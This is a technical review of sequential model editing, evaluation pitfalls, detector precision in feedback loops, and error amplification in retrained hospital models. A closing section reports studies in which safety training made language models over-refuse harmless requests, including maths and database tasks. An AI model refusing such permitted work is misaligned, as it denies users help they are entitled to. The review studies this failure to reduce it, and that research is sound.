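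The benchmark had 2,040 cases covering 140 functions. The researchers used 469 cases to make the edits, 647 to test the models on new problems involving the changed functions, and 924 to test them on problems involving unchanged functions. They tried seven editing methods on three models with about 7 billion weights each. Each model wrote five programs per problem, and the researchers ran them in a version of Python with the changed functions. A problem counted as solved if at least one program passed all its tests.

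The table gives the share of problems solved, as a range across the three models. The unedited models scored 1.00 on both sets. FT-L is fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change, A-GRACE adds a small trained network to GRACE's side memory, PMET is related to MEMIT, and MALMEN is a learned editor like MEND.

| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, successive edits | Unchanged functions, one edit | Unchanged functions, successive edits |
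|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.81–0.95 |
| FT-L | 0.63–0.68 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.33–0.40 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62–0.66 | 0.02–0.61 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.00–0.95 |
| MALMEN, MEMIT, PMET, ROME | 0.23–0.65 | 0.00 | 0.28–0.91 | 0.00 |

After successive edits with any of the four methods in the bottom row, none of the models could solve a single problem, including problems unrelated to the edits. A-GRACE ruined two of the models but left CodeQwen almost as good as it was after one edit. Fine-tuned models kept roughly a third of their original performance. GRACE did best, as expected, because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

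But GRACE's scores overstate how well the models learned the changes, because programs can often pass the tests without using the changed function. In a subset of the single-edit tests, CodeLlama with GRACE solved 41 percent of the problems but used the changed function correctly in only 13 percent. The researchers wrote ten more problems that required the changed function, and no method got any model past 20 percent on them, even after just one edit. GRACE's results after successive edits are therefore better evidence that the models could still program than that the edits had worked.

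The collapsed models failed in different ways. After MEMIT edits, none of the three could write a program that compiled. After PMET edits, CodeQwen repeated "def" without spaces. Python treats such a string as a valid name, so all of these outputs passed the compilation check, but none passed the functional tests.

### Which loss comes first, and whether tests would notice

Successive edits can cause the newest correction to fail, older corrections to disappear, or the model to get worse at general tasks. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with ROME and fine-tuning, models began to lose older corrections and general ability while new edits were still succeeding. With MEND, new edits soon failed too.

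Asking the corrected question again is the most obvious test, and usually the last to show a problem. A team would notice damage sooner by retesting all its past corrections and asking questions about neighbouring subjects. It also needs tests of general ability, which Gupta and colleagues found that earlier editing studies had left out. Even these tests can miss some damage, such as a loss of safety training, which may not show up in GLUE scores.

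Ren and colleagues' results with a reasoning model show why it matters when a team tests an edited model and which tests it uses. Before editing, the model averaged 53.5 percent on five sets of mathematics problems. After 10 ROME edits it scored 50.7 percent, a drop that a team might well accept, but after 100 it scored zero. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the average was almost unchanged at 53.1 percent. But in the sequential editing test, the model's score on questions unrelated to the edits fell from 15.5 to 8 percent.

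Some common scoring methods also make edited models look better than they are. Many studies use teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier words of the correct answer while testing whether the model can predict the next one. If the answer is "Royal College of Art", the model is given "Royal College of" before it has to produce "Art". In real use, it has to write the whole answer unaided. When Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 this way and had another model judge the answers, single edits with ROME and AlphaEdit succeeded about 80 percent of the time, well below the near-perfect results in earlier work. With the reasoning model, the figures were 36 and 43 percent. Sometimes an edit produced the right next word, but the model then returned to the old answer as it continued reasoning.

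A model that has collapsed and lost all its knowledge should still score about 50 percent on CounterFact, because the scores usually record whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. After MEMIT had made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues recorded CounterFact scores of 54.0 percent for the corrections, 52.7 for rewordings and 53.6 for neighbouring subjects, all close to chance. On zsRE, where the model has to produce the right answer, the corresponding scores were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.17 percent.

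Teams can also miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the one before it. If every edit removed 0.1 percent of a model's remaining ability, no ordinary test would detect the loss from a single edit, but a thousand edits would leave the model with about 37 percent of its original ability. Also comparing each version with the original would reveal the loss much earlier.

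## Which methods survive thousands of corrections?

On standard tests, several methods now preserve most of their corrections and most of the model's general ability after thousands of edits. Some restrict how the weights may change, while others leave the original weights alone and store corrections separately. But many experiments apply edits in batches, so the weights change fewer times than there are edits. A test of 2,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights only 20 times, whereas a team that fixed each flagged output as it arrived would change them 2,000 times.

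### Steering edits away from protected knowledge

MEMIT looks for a compromise between new facts and old ones, so each edit can cost the model a little of what it knew. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead allow only changes that have no effect on a sample of protected keys. If the columns of K₀ are those keys, a change Δ leaves their outputs alone when ΔK₀ = 0. The editor finds the directions that the protected keys don't use, known as the null space, and builds a matrix P that removes everything outside them. It then solves for the change to the weights:

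Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

As in MEMIT, K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the gaps between wanted and current values. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier corrections and is included to help preserve those corrections. The identity matrix I limits the size of the change.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor protects (0.6,0.8) and then corrects (1,0) to return (0,1). The only free direction is (0.8,−0.6), at right angles to the protected key. Leaving out the I term, the edited matrix is [[0,0.75],[1,0.25]]. Projection reaches this matrix in one step, while the two alternating edits approached it slowly. But the unprotected key (0,1) now returns (0.75,0.25). If the editor also protected that key, no free direction would remain and the editor couldn't make the correction.

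A real layer has thousands of directions, but few are completely unused. Fang and colleagues estimated the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treated a direction as free if the keys barely used it. The guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only the sampled keys.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, in batches of 100, Llama 3 preferred the new answer for 98.9 percent of the corrected statements and 94.2 percent of their rewordings. With MEMIT, the figures were 65.7 and 64.7 percent. AlphaEdit protects a broad sample of facts, but this evidently doesn't protect the facts closest to an edit. The share of neighbouring subjects for which the model still preferred the right answer fell from 89.5 percent before editing to 67.9 percent afterwards.

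Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same editing scores on the same three models. They then continued to 10,000 edits, testing after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000, probably because the editor calculates the free directions only once, from the original model, and their number is limited. Large-scale editing also lowered scores on two general tests and damaged the models' refusal behaviour, which matters if the edits are meant to make a model safer.

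AlphaEdit's advantage also varied across newer models. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to assumptions about how a model is built. Phi-3, for example, combines matrices that the older models keep separate.

### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSE, a method that keeps edited weights from growing. MOSE multiplies the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R, giving RW, instead of adding to W. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so the norm and singular values of W stay the same after any number of edits.

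MOSE chooses the R that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

The first part penalises changes to the outputs for protected keys, and the second penalises missing the target values V₁ for the new keys. The number λ sets the balance between them. A singular value decomposition gives the best R without gradual training.

If W is the identity, the orthogonal matrix R = [[0,1],[1,0]] changes the output for the key (1,0) from (1,0) to (0,1) by swapping the two coordinates. No orthogonal matrix could make that output (0,2), because orthogonal matrices preserve length and (0,2) is twice as long as (1,0). R also acts on every other output of the layer, so the key (0,1) now returns (1,0).

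Xu and colleagues made 4,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. With MOSE, Llama 3 8B kept 98.9 percent of the corrections and gave the new answer to 98.6 percent of reworded prompts, compared with 90.2 and 82.6 percent with AlphaEdit. MOSE did slightly better on Qwen2.5 7B, at 99.8 and 99.0 percent. ROME and MEMIT scored zero on both models. When the edits changed concepts instead of individual facts, MOSE kept only 78.6 percent of them on Llama 3 and 80.1 percent on Qwen2.5. Xu and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, models kept about 96 percent of their general ability.

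The penalty for disturbing protected outputs must account for much of these results, because stable weights can't fully explain them. Xu and colleagues also multiplied a matrix by a series of random orthogonal matrices, and its norm stayed constant, but random rotations would scramble the layer's outputs.

### Making a sequence of edits equal one joint edit

Editing thousands of facts together damages a model much less than editing them one at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues show how to handle corrections as they arrive and still produce the same weights as a single joint edit.

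A layer with a single weight shows why this helps. The weight starts at 0, the key is always 1, and the output should be 1. Ten users report the same mistake. The editor treats each report as a new correction and gives the old knowledge as much importance as one correction.

- An editor that ignores earlier corrections adds 1/2 each time, so the weight ends at 5.
- A history-regularised editor, which protects the keys of earlier corrections, takes smaller and smaller steps: 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11. The weight ends at about 2.02.
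- A joint edit gives 10/11, or about 0.91, close to the target.

After 1,000 reports, the three weights would be 500, about 6.5 and 0.999. The first two editors overshoot because they keep adding a share of the original gap after earlier edits have closed it. Real corrections rarely repeat exactly, but their keys overlap, so an editor can overshoot along the directions those keys share.

The batch-equivalent editor subtracts what earlier edits have already done:

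Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

- Δₜ is the total change to the original weights after t corrections.
- rₜ is the gap between the wanted value and the value the original weights return.
- Δₜ₋₁kₜ is the change that earlier edits have already made to this key's output.
- Aₜ adds up kkᵀ for the protected keys and every correction so far.

A history-regularised editor, as Liu and colleagues define it, uses the same Aₜ but leaves out the subtraction. Its total change always equals BₜAₜ⁻¹, the formula for a joint edit, where Bₜ is the sum of rkᵀ over all the corrections. Because Aₜ and Bₜ are sums, the order of the corrections doesn't affect the result.

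Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3 8B, one at a time, using a batch-equivalent version of MEMIT. The share of corrections that the model gave as its most probable answer fell from 98.8 percent after 1,000 edits to 91.3 percent after 10,000. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. With the history-regularised version of MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits and performance collapsed.

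Rounding errors can break the equivalence. A version of the editor that updated its previous result at every step ended at 81.2 percent instead of 91.3 percent. Computing each new set of weights from the original weights and the running sums A and B avoided this loss. This method would also let an engineer remove one correction by subtracting its terms from both sums.

The proof applies only if the editor treats each layer independently and takes its keys and gaps from the original model. MEMIT normally edits several layers in order, and each change alters the input to the next layer, so the proof does not cover it. Two adaptations to this setting still scored 89.7 and 93.8 percent on CounterFact, compared with 92.1 percent for a joint edit.

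Published results disagree about how many edits a method can withstand. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, while Xu and colleagues found that it still kept 90 percent of corrections after 4,000. Both used CounterFact, but with different versions of the model. A team therefore can't take a safe number of edits from a paper and would need to measure it on its own model.

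### Storing corrections beside the weights

A side memory avoids most of this damage, but it has to decide which inputs each stored correction should apply to.

GRACE gives every stored key a radius and applies the key's correction to any input whose internal activity falls within that distance of the key. Suppose new entries start with a radius of 3, the bank's first flagged message still has that radius, and a second flagged message lands at a distance of 4 from it. The two regions would overlap. If both messages need the same label, GRACE widens the first region to a radius of 6 and adds no new entry. If they need different labels, it stores the second message and gives each a radius of 2, half the distance between them. GRACE would then stop applying the first correction to a rewording 2.5 away from the first message.

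The store can stay small when many corrections share an answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed only 137 keys to make 1,000 question-answering edits to a small T5 model. T5's score on its original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69, and its score on the corrected questions was 0.96. But 1,392 corrections to biographies needed 1,341 keys, because nearly every correct sentence was different. With about 4,500 entries, T5 took 1.32 times as long to answer. This delay stays the same as the store grows, until the store no longer fits in memory.

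GRACE handles rewordings of corrected questions poorly. In *REPAIR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama 3 with zsRE questions. After 1,000 edits, the model answered 93 percent of the corrected questions correctly, but only 8 percent of their rewordings, which makes GRACE little better than the lookup tables that engineers used in 2020. A larger starting radius would catch more rewordings, but it would also apply corrections to more unrelated questions.

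*Transformer-Patcher* adds one artificial neuron to the model's last feed-forward layer for each mistake, or for each wrong token in a longer answer. The layer's new output is:

old output + a × v

Here v is the correction, and a measures how strongly the input activates the new neuron. Training raises a for the flagged input and pushes it close to zero for unrelated inputs, using up to 40,000 stored examples from the model's earlier data. Without the push toward zero, a question-answering model kept only 15 percent of its original test performance.

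In the longest question-answering run, the method made 2,308 edits to a 139-million-weight model. The unedited model made 2,766 mistakes on the same questions, so some edits also prevented later mistakes. The final model was 4.5 percent larger and kept 97 percent of its corrections and about 95 percent of its original test performance. The corrections also held for 81 percent of reworded questions. The method did much better on rewordings than GRACE, but the model was tiny by current standards.

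### Deciding when to use a stored correction

WISE keeps a second copy of one weight matrix and edits only the copy. For each input, it calculates a routing score:

score = ‖a(W′ − W)‖

W is the original matrix, W′ is the edited copy, and a is the activity entering them. The score measures how much the layer's output would change if the copy replaced the original. WISE uses the copy if the score is above a threshold and the original otherwise.

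Routing fails if a reworded question scores too low, because the model then gives its old wrong answer. It also fails if an unrelated question scores too high. Wang and colleagues describe an edit meant to teach a model that an athletics competition began in 2006. The edited model got the competition's start date wrong, but it answered "2006" when asked when the fifth season of a television show came out.

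REPAIR tries to catch such failures by testing its side memories. After each round of editing, it collects the corrections that still fail and calculates an error rate for each memory. If the errors pass a limit, it deletes the worst memory and trains a new one on the failed cases. It also groups similar corrections during training, which makes the routing scores for edited and unrelated questions easier to tell apart. In one comparison, grouping raised locality from 29.4 to 42.5 percent but lowered accuracy on the corrections from 43.5 to 23.1 percent.

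After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, the model edited with REPAIR retained 68 percent of the corrections and correctly answered 65 percent of their rewordings. With WISE, the figures were 45 and 44 percent. REPAIR did better but still lost almost a third of the corrections, so these results don't show that it works for thousands of edits.

Liu and colleagues compared several side memories with a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's most probable answer was the expected one. IKE puts examples of the correction in the prompt, SERAC uses a trained classifier to decide when to consult its memory, and MEMOIR assigns edits to different parts of an added memory.

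| Method | Corrected questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

Scores on unrelated questions are very low, and the unedited model probably scores about 21.6 percent too, since GRACE and SERAC get that score without changing its weights. SERAC's results are what one would expect if its router never used the memory. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit handled rewordings best but lost a few corrections.

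WISE kept 97 percent of its corrections after 10,000 edits here, but only 45 percent after 1,000 edits in Wang and colleagues' test. The benchmarks differ, and each team was comparing a rival's method with its own, so the rankings are less certain than the precise scores make them appear.

### What happens when edited models answer freely

Most scores for constrained edits come from tests that don't require the model to write an answer unaided. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier words of the correct answer, with having the model generate the whole answer itself. Every method did worse without this help, and the weakest methods lost the most.

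Mistakes early in an answer explain much of the drop. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each word right when the previous words are correct, teacher forcing, which supplies those correct words, scores it at 90 percent per word on average. But the model would write a whole five-word answer correctly only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). *The Mirage of Model Editing* therefore recommends against teacher forcing in tests.

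Later researchers have responded to this criticism to different degrees. Ren and colleagues let edited models answer freely and found much lower success, even for single edits. Suresh and Hariharan kept AlphaEdit's original CounterFact test, which checks only whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Liu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the new answer must be the most probable of all, but it still doesn't evaluate a full reply.

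Scores depend heavily on the test. AlphaEdit scored 94 percent on rewordings for Llama 3 after 2,000 edits when the model only had to prefer the new answer. On the stricter test, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT scored 71.5 percent after 300 edits. The two methods differ, but accumulated damage is unlikely to explain the lower score after so few edits.

AlphaEdit's results for freely written text are also in doubt. Fang and colleagues scored how well the edited model's writing matched reference text about the new fact, and reported 32.4 for Llama 3. Suresh and Hariharan got 3.4 and could not find the cause of the gap in the released code. Their score for the unedited model was also far lower than Fang and colleagues had reported, so the gap more likely comes from a difference in scoring than from a failure of the edits.

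### Clean facts and messy behaviour

CounterFact and zsRE mostly contain short facts with one subject and one accepted answer. Flags on a deployed model often concern behaviour that is harder to define. Suppose a model tells a user who missed a pill to take two the next day. The safe answer depends on the medicine, and the same bad advice could appear in thousands of conversations about other drugs. An edit tied to one drug's name would leave the advice in most of those conversations unchanged, and a GRACE entry might apply to little beyond the original question.

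Even when a correction concerns a fact, the model may not update other answers that depend on that fact. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID would not update its answer about the second-to-last pandemic. Liu and colleagues list similar problems as unsolved, including edits that change the wording of an answer without changing how the model reasons, and corrections about the same subject that interfere with each other.

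The experiments therefore support the claim that some editors can store thousands of separate facts without ruining a model, but they provide little evidence that an editor could correct thousands of outputs flagged for tone, judgement or unsafe advice. For those outputs, it matters more that the correction carries over to new situations than that it gets the flagged case right.

### Collecting corrections and retraining

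A team can collect corrections for some weeks and then fine-tune the model on all of them, instead of editing after every flag. If each round of fine-tuning starts from the same fixed checkpoint, damage from earlier releases doesn't carry over to later ones. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, which took 21 days on 2,048 processors for the first LLaMA, according to Hartvigsen and colleagues.

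The starting point alone doesn't protect the model, because one bad training run can badly damage it. Hartvigsen and colleagues tried periodically retraining T5 on all its past corrections. The model scored 0.99 on the corrected questions, but its score on the original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.27. Mixing in older training data, as Pioneer Agent does, is the obvious remedy. The team must also keep every correction and still test each candidate before release.

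How the team trains also matters. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one correction at a time and merged each change into the weights, the models scored zero after 300 edits. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training on the whole set of corrections repeatedly. Neither group compared periodic retraining with the best new editors over thousands of corrections, so there is no direct evidence of which would work better on plain facts.

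The case for retraining is stronger when the fault is messy behaviour. Engineers can include many examples of the same fault, together with similar cases where the old behaviour was right, without having to find a subject or a key. Waiting for the next release also gives reviewers time to discard bad flags before they affect the weights. An edit or a side memory makes more sense for a wrong fact that needs fixing sooner, such as an outdated emergency phone number.

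*Transformer-Patcher* recommends combining a side memory with periodic retraining. Patches fix mistakes as they appear, and once enough mistakes have accumulated, engineers fine-tune the original model on all of them and remove the patches. The side memory therefore holds only the corrections made since the last retraining.

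## What happens when the detector is wrong?

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, falls as faults become rarer. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 0.1 percent (1,000) are faulty. A detector catches 90 percent of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones:

- Correct flags: 90 percent of 1,000 = 900
- False flags: 1 percent of 999,000 = 9,990
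- Precision: 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3 percent

If every flag led to an edit, about eleven edits in twelve would change an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. Catching all 1,000 faulty outputs would raise precision only to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a false positive rate of 1 percent sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. If the real rate is 1.5 percent, they get 750, and a test on equal numbers of good and bad emails would probably not reveal the difference.

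Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The detector in the example is 99.0 percent accurate, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.9 percent. For this reason, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy.

A detector's precision can also be much lower in use than on a test set, because the behaviour it looks for may be rarer. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors of rogue behaviour by AI agents on data in which 8.1 percent of cases were rogue. The best detector, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4 percent of the rogue cases with a false positive rate of 5.6 percent, so about 60 percent of its alerts were right. If only 0.1 percent of cases were rogue, the same detector's precision would be 1.7 percent.

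A successful correction loop makes this problem worse. If edits removed nine tenths of the faults in the first example, the detector would still wrongly flag about 10,000 outputs per million, but it would find only 90 real faults. Its precision would fall from 8.3 to 0.9 percent even though the detector had not changed.

### When an edit is worth making

Suppose a justified edit gains b and an unjustified one costs h, measured in the same units. If p is the precision, the average gain from acting on a flag is:

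pb − (1 − p)h

This is positive only when:

p > h / (b + h)

If a justified edit does as much good as an unjustified one does harm, more than half of the flags must be right for editing to do more good than harm overall. At a precision of 8.3 percent, editing meets that standard only if a justified edit does more than 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

Both numbers change in a real loop. If thirty flags come from one underlying fault and the first edit fixes it, the other twenty-nine edits have no benefit. Damage from successive edits can also build up, so h may rise. A loop that was worthwhile for the first hundred edits could become harmful later, even if the detector stays the same.

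The rule also explains why a company might filter answers with a detector that it shouldn't use for training. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that look for dangerous biology requests to Claude Fable 5. When one flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic accepted extra false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. If letting a dangerous request through were a thousand times as harmful as switching models needlessly, the filter would do more good than harm at any precision above about 0.1 percent. But a false flag used for training could affect many later users, so h would be much larger.

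### What human review changes

Suppose reviewers check all 10,890 flags in the first example and uphold 95 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, a precision of 63 percent. If b and h are equal, editing now does more good than harm on average. At two minutes per flag, the review takes 363 hours.

Precision after review depends heavily on how often reviewers approve false flags. If they upheld 15 percent of them, precision would be only 36 percent. A reviewer who sees hundreds of flags a day, nearly all of them false, might well become careless, and one who sees the detector's verdict first may be inclined to agree. Having reviewers judge some outputs without knowing which the detector flagged would show how much its verdict influences them.

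A second automatic check can also catch some of the detector's errors. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a low-compute probe that reads Claude's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, because it can't correct an error they both make, such as mistaking a chemistry student's question for a weapons request.

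### How mistakes become training data

A false flag causes one bad edit, but it can do more damage if it also changes the data used to train and test later versions. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied this feedback loop, which they call error amplification, in hospital prediction models. A model's errors corrupt future labels, and updates then reinforce those errors. Eventually the model may predict its own past outputs instead of the outcomes it was built to predict.

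In one example, an intensive-care model wrongly predicts that a patient is terminally ill. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The death makes the prediction look correct, so the next update trains the model to make similar predictions.

Adam and colleagues express this as a rule for changing labels. Let y be the outcome without the model's error, with 1 for death and 0 for survival, and let ŷ be the outcome in the training data:

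- If y = 1, then ŷ = 1.
- If y = 0 and the model predicts survival, then ŷ = 0.
- If y = 0 and the model predicts death, then ŷ = 1 with probability p, and otherwise ŷ = 0.

Here p is the probability that a false prediction of death comes true, not the precision. It can be below 1 because doctors may ignore the prediction or the patient may survive anyway. Most of the experiments use the worst case, p = 1, in which every false prediction of death comes true.

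The researchers simulated the loop on MIMIC-IV, which contains two decades of records from a Boston intensive-care unit. They used about 31,000 samples to predict death within 48 hours. They trained the first models on data from 1996 to 1998, then retrained them every year and tested each version on the following year's patients. Because they flipped the labels themselves, they could still compare every prediction with the original outcome.

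#### False positive rates of 0.19 and 0.09

These models give each patient a risk score, and a threshold turns the score into a prediction. A common choice is the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found. On MIMIC-IV, that threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues instead recommend setting a minimum acceptable F1 score with clinicians and choosing the threshold that meets it with the fewest false positives. This reduced the false positive rate to 0.09.

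The 0.19 threshold, which had been chosen to maximise F1 scores, gave better F1 scores at first. But from about 2002 onward, models with the 0.09 threshold had a higher AUC on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The 0.09 threshold eventually produced better F1 scores too.

No false positive rate is safe for every task, because the damage depends on how many good cases there are to mislabel. A rate of 1 percent corrupts 0.99 percent of all labels if 99 percent of cases are good, but only 0.01 percent if 1 percent are good. Even the 0.99 percent figure understates the effect on a rare class. If all the detector's false flags in the million-output example entered the training data, only about 1 percent of all labels would be wrong, but 91 percent of the outputs labelled faulty would be good.

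Correcting labels can work better than making the threshold stricter. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a false positive rate of 0.2, where half the errors were kept out of the training data, with a model at 0.1, where all the errors got in. Both started with about the same number of corrupted labels, but the first deteriorated considerably less. The errors left in its training data were a random half, whereas the stricter threshold removed only borderline errors and left the high-confidence ones. This is a good argument for human review, although the simulation assumed that reviewers miss errors at random, which real reviewers won't.

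#### Model capacity and update frequency

Adam and colleagues tried five models, from logistic regression to a network with four hidden layers. Model size made no clear difference at a false positive rate of 0.1. At 0.2, logistic regression deteriorated much less than the deeper networks, which had enough capacity to learn the corrupted labels. Without error amplification, the largest network eventually did better than logistic regression. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting how closely a network fits its data, substantially reduced the damage.

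Updating after every 500 records was no worse than updating after every 2,500 when the researchers kept all the data, but frequent updates did significantly more harm when they discarded older data. Suppose a team has 10,000 correct records and then collects 20,000 more, a tenth of them with flipped labels. If it keeps everything, 5 percent of the labels are wrong halfway through and 6.7 percent at the end. If it trains only on recent records, the share reaches 10 percent once the original data have dropped out.

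#### Remedies

Researchers have several methods for finding wrong labels in training data, such as retraining without one example and checking whether the model improves. On an income dataset, these methods found random label errors fairly well but were worse at finding errors the model itself had caused. On a credit dataset, none of them found model-caused errors better than chance. These errors are probably harder to find because they follow patterns the model has already learned.

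Simpler remedies worked better. The most effective one on the hospital data was to discard every new example that the model had predicted as positive, so that its predictions of death could never become training labels. Giving less weight to suspicious examples also helped, but it took much more computation and slowed learning when there was no error amplification to prevent. Adam and colleagues recommend Hausman rescaling, which takes little computation and uses the known false positive rate to discourage very confident positive predictions. Rescaling helped less on the income data.

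### Why the measured scores can look fine

Corrupted labels can hide a model's mistakes. For example, of 1,000 patients, 100 would die whatever the model predicted. The model correctly predicts 90 of these deaths, but with a false positive rate of 0.19, it also predicts death for 171 of the 900 patients who would have survived. In the worst case, all 171 then die.

The hospital now has 271 deaths on record, including all 261 patients the model predicted would die. Its measured precision is therefore 100 percent, and it appears to have found 96 percent of the deaths. But only 90 of its 261 predictions (34 percent) were right before doctors acted on them. Retraining on these outcomes would make the model more confident about the patients it had misjudged.

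Before using a model, hospitals often run a silent trial, which hides the model's predictions from doctors and compares them with real outcomes. Such a trial can't detect error amplification, because hidden predictions don't change treatment. New models can also inherit the problem from older systems. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show how ignoring existing warning systems can produce paradoxical evaluations of new models.

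### Retraining a hospital warning system in Toronto

Correct predictions can corrupt training data too. CHARTwatch has predicted which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. If an alert prompts doctors to save a patient, the patient's record shows no deterioration, and retraining on that record teaches the model that similar patients are safe. Adam and colleagues do not count this as error amplification because it starts with a correct prediction. Colacci, Adam and colleagues call it contamination bias in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*.

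The researchers first estimated how often an alert prevented deterioration by surveying clinicians in real time about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewing the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed. The researchers then simulated retraining with different types of model and different assumptions about how many deteriorating patients the model found and how often an alert saved one.

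Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2 percent, but the losses added up. If a model with an AUC of 0.85 lost 0.01 at each yearly retraining, it would fall to 0.75 after ten years, though no single year's drop would look alarming. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch's real performance assumed that alerts prevented deterioration in about 10 percent of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated, and a more effective warning system would contaminate its own retraining data more.

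Colacci and colleagues also tried removing from the data every patient who had received an alert but had not deteriorated, since the alert might have changed the outcome. They conclude that this may reduce contamination. But it also removes the false alarms. Every remaining patient with an alert did deteriorate, so the retrained model gets no examples of wrong alerts.

Other simulations found larger losses. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes simulations by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which one mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly identifies) after retraining. Specificity, unlike AUC, depends on the chosen threshold, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The Toronto study has the advantage of basing its assumptions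 partly on what doctors did after real alerts.

### How refusals spread in language models

False flags on a language model's outputs often concern safety. A detector wrongly flags a harmless request as dangerous, and the correction trains the model to refuse it. The model may then also refuse similar requests that no detector has flagged.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe responses to more than 90 percent of harmful test prompts. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), rose above 20 percent. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10 percent during the early and middle stages of training.

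They explain this by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on each prompt would move the weights. For two prompts x and x′:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when training on one prompt would move the weights in a similar direction to training on the other. It was large for pairs of harmful and harmless-looking prompts and stayed large throughout training, so learning to refuse one also taught the models to refuse the other. Likewise, when two keys overlap in a ROME edit, part of the correction for one also applies to the other.

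Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, rewrote harmful training requests to remove only the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6 percent of these rewritten requests. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them, along with 96 percent of much looser rewordings, such as a question about obtaining office documents safely.

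Even with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples in the training data, the same model went from refusing no school mathematics problems to refusing 96 percent of them, and from refusing 0.8 percent of database tasks to refusing 99 percent. The researchers suggest that it refused database tasks partly because words like "drop" and "inject" are routine commands there but appear in harmful requests elsewhere. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the model still refused none of the mathematics problems and only 2.1 percent of the database tasks.

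Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones worked much better. Training on 248 cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers, cut refusals to 1 percent for mathematics and 5.4 percent for databases. This supports Pioneer Agent's practice of training on near misses. But the model still refused 56 percent of another set of harmless requests, up from 10 percent before training. It also complied with slightly more harmful requests than after training on the ordinary examples.

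Lu and colleagues instead trained the models to separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes before teaching them to refuse. On one difficult test, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights went from answering 34 percent of harmless prompts to answering 71 percent, with almost no loss of safety. The wording of refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a safety answer into a refusal statement and a reason for refusing, and finds that the stock statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

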